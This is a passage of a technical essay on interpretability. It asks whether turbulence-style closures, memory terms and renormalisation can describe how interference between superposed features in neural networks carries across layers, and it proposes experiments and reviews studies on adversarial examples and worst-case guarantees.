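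The simplest solution is to predict across one MLP at a time, from the features after attention to those after the MLP, because the residual stream at that position then determines the result. A predictor given the whole stream instead of the features can serve as a control. If it is flexible enough, it should gain nothing from earlier layers, so any gain measures the predictor's own limitations.

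Another possible cause is that layers partly cancel each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source models. If a layer removes 30% of what the previous one added to a feature, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - 0.3\,(x_\ell - x_{\ell-1}) = 0.7\,x_\ell + 0.3\,x_{\ell-1}.$$

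The weight on the earlier layer is 0.3, close to the false memory in the noisy example, but here it arises without reading errors or interference. The complete stream must contain other information about what the previous layer wrote. A feature list that omits this information would have real memory for a reason unrelated to overlapping directions.

### Isolating interference

Small networks with known features allow more decisive tests. A researcher could build a multilayer network whose feature strengths follow a chosen rule, store the features along overlapping directions, and run the regression on three sets of variables. If the regression uses the exact strengths of all features, adding earlier layers should not improve a nonlinear predictor, which checks the procedure. If it uses the exact strengths of only some features, any improvement from earlier layers comes from the omitted features.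 If it uses overlapping linear readouts of the same subset, the additional improvement shows how much readout errors contribute.

The next step is to change the overlaps while keeping the rule and the number of features fixed. If the directions are random, widening the layer from 256 to 1,024 dimensions should cut the variance of the cross-talk to about a quarter, and the share of a change that returns to its source should fall by the same factor. With at least as many dimensions as features, the directions can be made perpendicular, and any memory that then remains must have another cause. This control is harder to apply to language models, because a wider model may learn more features.

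A more specific test is to draw new directions for each layer. This should remove most of the memory that comes from repeated overlaps, as in the Hopfield network that recalls a sequence, without changing the amount of cross-talk at any one layer.

In trained language models, researchers can make a weaker comparison, between inputs with few active features and inputs with many. Interference grows with the number of active features, so if it causes the gain from earlier layers, that gain should grow too. But the dictionary may reconstruct inputs with many active features less accurately, which could also increase the gain. Comparing inputs with similar reconstruction errors and repeating the test with better dictionaries would help separate the two causes.

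### Results that would support or refute the analogy

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| In small networks, memory grows with the overlaps and disappears when directions are perpendicular | Interference can create memory, as the analogy requires |
| Earlier layers don't help, but a large unpredictable leftover remains | Interference may act as noise, so a model with random errors and no memory could be enough |
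| Memory is equally strong with perpendicular directions | Interference is not its cause |
| In language models, the gain vanishes with nonlinear predictors or better dictionaries | The apparent memory came from the method |
| In language models, the gain survives these controls and rises with the number of active features | Interference probably contributes to memory in trained networks |
| Present features predict the next ones almost perfectly | The description is nearly closed, and there is little for the analogy to explain |

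The strongest evidence against the analogy would be a failure in the small networks even when they omit known features and reuse the same directions, because those conditions favour memory most. A failure only in language models would be weaker evidence, because their layers might use sufficiently different directions or correct errors before they return.

A positive result would also have to hold over several layers. A fitted memory term might improve predictions of the next layer but increase the error when the model runs on its own output, as happened with the transcoders trained on the original stream. The researcher should therefore start the models with and without the memory term from the same early features, run them forward without corrections from the network, and compare their errors at the final layer.

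## Where does the comparison with turbulence break down?

Even if the proposed tests found memory caused by interference, turbulence modelling methods might not transfer to neural networks. They rely on properties of fluids, such as the ordering of eddies by size and the conservation of energy, that may have no counterpart among features.

### Features have no sizes

An eddy's size determines whether a filter removes it, and indicates roughly how long it lasts and which other eddies it interacts with most. Features have no such property, though a researcher could rank them by how often they are active or by how much the loss rises when they are removed. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* also considers the eigenvalues of a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs.

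These rankings can differ. A feature active on one token in a million barely affects the average loss, but it may determine the output whenever it is active.

A ranking also needs a sensible place to cut. If the importances were 100, 80, 60, 0.1 and 0.05, one could keep three features and drop the rest. Physicists call such a jump in a list of eigenvalues a spectral gap. The activity of features doesn't seem to have one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that importance followed a power law. They counted "effective" features with

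$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activity. Two equally active latents count as 2, while two with shares of 99% and 1% count as 1.06. In one early MLP, 21,000 latents were active on some input, but the effective number was only 5,600.

A power law has no natural cutoff. If each latent's activity is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the latents ranked 1,000 and 1,001 differ in activity by 0.1%, and those ranked below 1,000 still hold about 29% of the total.

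Another measure might still show a gap. A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes looking for one in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input would change the output on another. The kernel defines a random walk that is more likely to step between closely linked inputs. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this walk corresponds to a time scale of $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and smaller, the time scales for 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5 are about 99, 49 and 1.4 steps. The gap between 0.98 and 0.5 suggests three groups of inputs between which the walk rarely moves. Without a gap, a researcher has no reason to trust a coarse description.

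The post reports no experiments. The steps of the walk also aren't layers, so a gap alone would not show that the omitted features change quickly with depth.

But turbulence has no gap between resolved and unresolved scales at the filter width either, and eddy viscosity still often works. This is partly because the energy cascade fixes how fast the resolved eddies must lose energy. A feature-level closure without a gap would need a similar constraint.

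### No conserved energy

The nonlinear term in the Navier-Stokes equations moves energy between eddies without changing the total energy. The Smagorinsky model follows from the resulting energy balance and the units of the quantities involved.

For the residual stream, the corresponding calculation gives

$$\lVert x_{\ell+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert x_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\,x_\ell\cdot F_\ell + \lVert F_\ell\rVert^2.$$

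No known law makes the last two terms cancel, and in many models the stream grows from layer to layer. Most transformers also rescale each layer's input, so the stream's length hardly affects what the layer computes. One can measure how much each layer adds, but these measurements don't restrict the form of a closure. Features also have no units from which to guess a formula.

The lower bound on total squared overlap applies to one set of directions at a time. It looks a little like a budget because it constrains a total, but it doesn't determine how interference at one layer affects the next.

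A closure doesn't need a conserved quantity, since the Mori-Zwanzig equation doesn't require one. Parish and Duraisamy derived the form of their memory term from the equations of motion. Researchers know a network's equations exactly because they have its weights, but a closure derived from them could be as complicated as the network, whereas the Smagorinsky model has one constant.

### Layers are few and unlike one another

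The fluctuation-dissipation relation between memory and noise assumes stationary statistics, but a network's statistics change with depth. In Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again near the end.

Networks also have few layers. If every step in a 96-layer network followed the same rule, 95 memory matrices would cover all possible lags. With a different rule at each step, it would take 4,560 matrices. Keeping only the three most recent earlier layers at each step reduces this to 282, but each matrix may still be very large.

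Researchers can make up for the short runs by averaging over many inputs, but they have to estimate the memory and the noise separately for each layer.

Treating token position as time is more promising. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every token, and a long text may have roughly stationary statistics. If we treat the source of the text and the network as a single stationary system, the relation should hold under Mori's projection. But this concerns memory across tokens, whereas the main comparison is about memory across layers.

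### Interference can carry signal

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) showed that interference between features in superposition can be useful when the features are correlated. In the usual account, interference is an error that networks keep small or filter out.

Suppose that two features always have the same strength $f$, and a layer stores both in one dimension along a direction of length $1/\sqrt2$. The readout of the first is

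$$\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2 = f.$$

Half of this correct reading comes from interference, so removing the interference would make the reading wrong. More generally, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct its features perfectly if their values vary along no more independent directions than the layer has dimensions. When it does, the interference in feature $i$ is exactly $(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)f_i$, the part of $f_i$ that the feature's own direction leaves out.

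The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage, and trained an autoencoder with a ReLU output to compress and reconstruct these lists. In one example, "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas" when both appeared. If a passage named all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

The effect was stronger for words related to the Beatles. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only input, the autoencoder reconstructed almost nothing, but in real passages it explained more than half of each word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it.

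Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, favours exploiting correlations between features over filtering out interference. Filtering out interference requires a vector of about unit length for each feature, so the squared weights for 10,000 features add up to about 10,000. Exploiting correlations in 1,000 dimensions requires squared weights that add up to only about 1,000.

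The Mori-Zwanzig formalism can accommodate useful interference, because the projection puts whatever can be predicted from the resolved features into the Markov term. In the two-feature example, if a description follows only $f_1$, the best estimate of $f_2$ is $f_1$, and no noise remains. Unresolved eddies in turbulence can also return energy to the large-scale flow.

The more important difference is that training adjusts the overlaps between feature directions to reduce the loss, while no similar process adjusts eddies to benefit the large-scale flow. A formula that assumes random feature directions can therefore get both the average and the size of the interference wrong. The benefit of these overlaps depends on correlations in the data. If a passage mentions winter months but not Christmas, the overlaps between those features provide false evidence for "Christmas", which the ReLU and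 a negative bias have to suppress.

The autoencoder had one compressed layer and only reconstructed its input. The study doesn't show how much of a language model's interference is constructive, or when a network will use interference instead of filtering it out.

### Does a closure carry over to another network?

Small eddies behave similarly in many flows, so modellers can use roughly the same Smagorinsky constant for different problems. Interference between features, however, can vary even when the same network is trained twice. In Olah and colleagues' toy model, the interference weights from two training runs were unrelated.

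When the data are more structured, training runs agree much better. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from five random starts on each of four datasets. The overlaps between the directions that represent the classes in the final layer were similar across runs, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. In artificial data, the overlaps varied widely between runs when the features were independent, but were almost identical when each feature often occurred with the same set of other features.

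The data therefore seem to determine much of the interference between classes. Features in the middle of a network may be less consistent between runs, but the study did not compare them.

Turbulence is also less universal than this contrast suggests, since Girimaji argues that memory kernels depend on the flow. A closure for networks could similarly combine one general formula with a few quantities measured in each network. The earlier formula for a ReLU's average output has this form, and its measured quantity is the spread of the cross-talk. Still, networks with different weights follow different rules even before any closure is applied, unlike flows of the same fluid, which all obey the same equations.

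### The full state is already available

Engineers use turbulence models because simulating every eddy takes too much computation. A researcher studying a neural network can compute every activation exactly, and usually has to, just to find out which features are active. A closure is therefore unlikely to save computation, and its main use would be to explain what the network does.

A turbulence model that predicts the average drag on a wing is useful even if nobody can interpret its constants. A feature-level model is also meant to be interpretable, and a fitted memory term could improve its predictions while making it harder to interpret. With 16,000 latents per layer, one full memory matrix has 256 million entries. If such a matrix improves the predictions, it may be more helpful to treat the improvement as a sign that the description lacks a variable, and to look for that variable.

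Prediction still matters for inputs that nobody has run, for example when a researcher wants to claim that a network never behaves in a certain way. A reliable closed description could support such a claim if it also held on unusual inputs, but closures fitted to averages are weakest there.

### Inputs chosen to exploit overlaps

In the earlier layer with 40,960 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features typically produced cross-talk of 0.11 in one readout. But if someone deliberately activated the 50 features with the largest positive overlaps with that readout, which average about 0.052, the cross-talk would total 2.6, more than the signal from a fully active feature.

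Such a choice is extremely unlikely to occur by chance, so it has almost no effect on the average error. Rare events matter in turbulence too, for example when a small vortex catches a particle, but nobody searches the small eddies for the most damaging arrangement.

People search for inputs that make networks fail. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that causes a network to give the wrong answer. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) suggested that superposition might contribute to this vulnerability. According to Shi and colleagues, as superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable.

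Stevinson and colleagues found clearer evidence in small networks that had to identify the class with the most support in the input. When the networks had fewer dimensions than classes, the attacks that caused errors closely matched predictions from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed. The arrangement of the overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks with different arrangements and 98% of the time between networks with nearly the same arrangement.

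The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When ten classes were represented in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted much of an attack's effect on the classes not directly involved (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional classifier, so something other than overlap probably explains much of its vulnerability. The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate on ordinary images (59% against 89%). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

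Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the stronger possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their case rests partly on the finding that adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it, reduced superposition in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more autoencoder latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage, images from the stronger attack activated 351 latents, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

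Bereska and colleagues counted effective features and got a different result. Adversarial training increased the count by up to a factor of two in classifiers with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in classifiers with ten. In a version of ResNet-18, the count fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. They suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks without it have to drop some.

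The two studies measured different things. Reconstruction can improve for reasons unrelated to superposition, and the effective count measures how widely activity spreads across latents, not how much their directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis also note that nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a realistic network and observe the effect on robustness. The controlled experiments show that overlaps can cause adversarial examples, but it is unknown how often they do so in large networks.

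A closure could use a worst-case bound instead of an average. If $k$ features are active with strengths of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds $\mu$, the cross-talk can't exceed $k\mu$. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 50 active features, every overlap must be below 0.002. By the lower bound on squared overlaps, 40,960 features would then need at least 35,000 dimensions, which leaves almost no superposition. A useful guarantee would need something else, such as restrictions on which features can be active together or correction by later layers.

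### Can renormalisation bound what a description leaves out?

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* sets out a research agenda for obtaining worst-case guarantees from renormalisation, a physics framework for relating descriptions of a system at different scales. In each step, a physicist averages out the finest details and adjusts the remaining description so that it still gives the correct large-scale measurements. Repeating this step shows which parts of the description matter at large scales. Physicists call an effect irrelevant if it shrinks with each step and relevant if it grows. After ten steps, an effect that halves each time is about a thousandth of its original size, while one that grows by half each time is about 58 times as large.

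One reason to apply this to networks is that language has structure at many scales, from grammar within a phrase to the topic of a document, and networks that learn it presumably organise their features in a similar way. Current tools such as sparse autoencoders are designed for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't limit the harm that the missing part could do. The agenda's goal is to guarantee that changing only the details left out of a given coarse description cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. In the agenda, this property is called separation of scales. With such a guarantee, researchers could rule out some dangerous behaviour without understanding every feature.

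The main doubt is whether networks have this property. In physics, distance or energy sets the scale, and interactions are mostly local, which limits how strongly small details can affect large ones. Features in a network have no obvious distance between them, and attention can connect any two positions in a text. The agenda acknowledges that researchers will have to find the relevant scales by experiment, and that guarantees proved for idealised networks may weaken in real ones. It also warns of "dangerously irrelevant" features, whose effects shrink under coarse-graining but still change large-scale behaviour. The Fruit of Preterition post has the same aim as the agenda but says its method does not yet have an equivalent of a fixed point, which is a description that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Fixed points explain why physical systems with different details can behave alike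 at large scales.

Renormalisation is especially successful at critical points, where fluctuations occur at all sizes and follow power laws. It works there without a gap between scales because most small-scale details lose their influence as the scale increases. The power law in feature activity therefore doesn't determine whether the method would work for networks. That depends more on whether the discarded features lose their combined influence, even if no gap separates them from the retained ones.

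Adversarial examples give some reason to doubt that networks have a separation of scales, since many small contributions can add up to a large change in the output. Another reason is that Bushnaq and colleagues searched for and found damaging combinations of the weight pieces that their method leaves out. Neither result rules out separation of scales, because a different choice of what to discard might be safer.

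Researchers can test a proposed description by using an optimiser to search for the most harmful change within the discarded part, then comparing its effect with that of random changes of the same size. If random changes do little but the search finds a damaging one, the description may be a good average-case closure, but it can't provide a worst-case guarantee. If the search finds no damaging change either, that is encouraging but not proof, since a better search might find one. The agenda proposes starting with toy models trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, where researchers could check which details the network needs and perhaps prove a bound.
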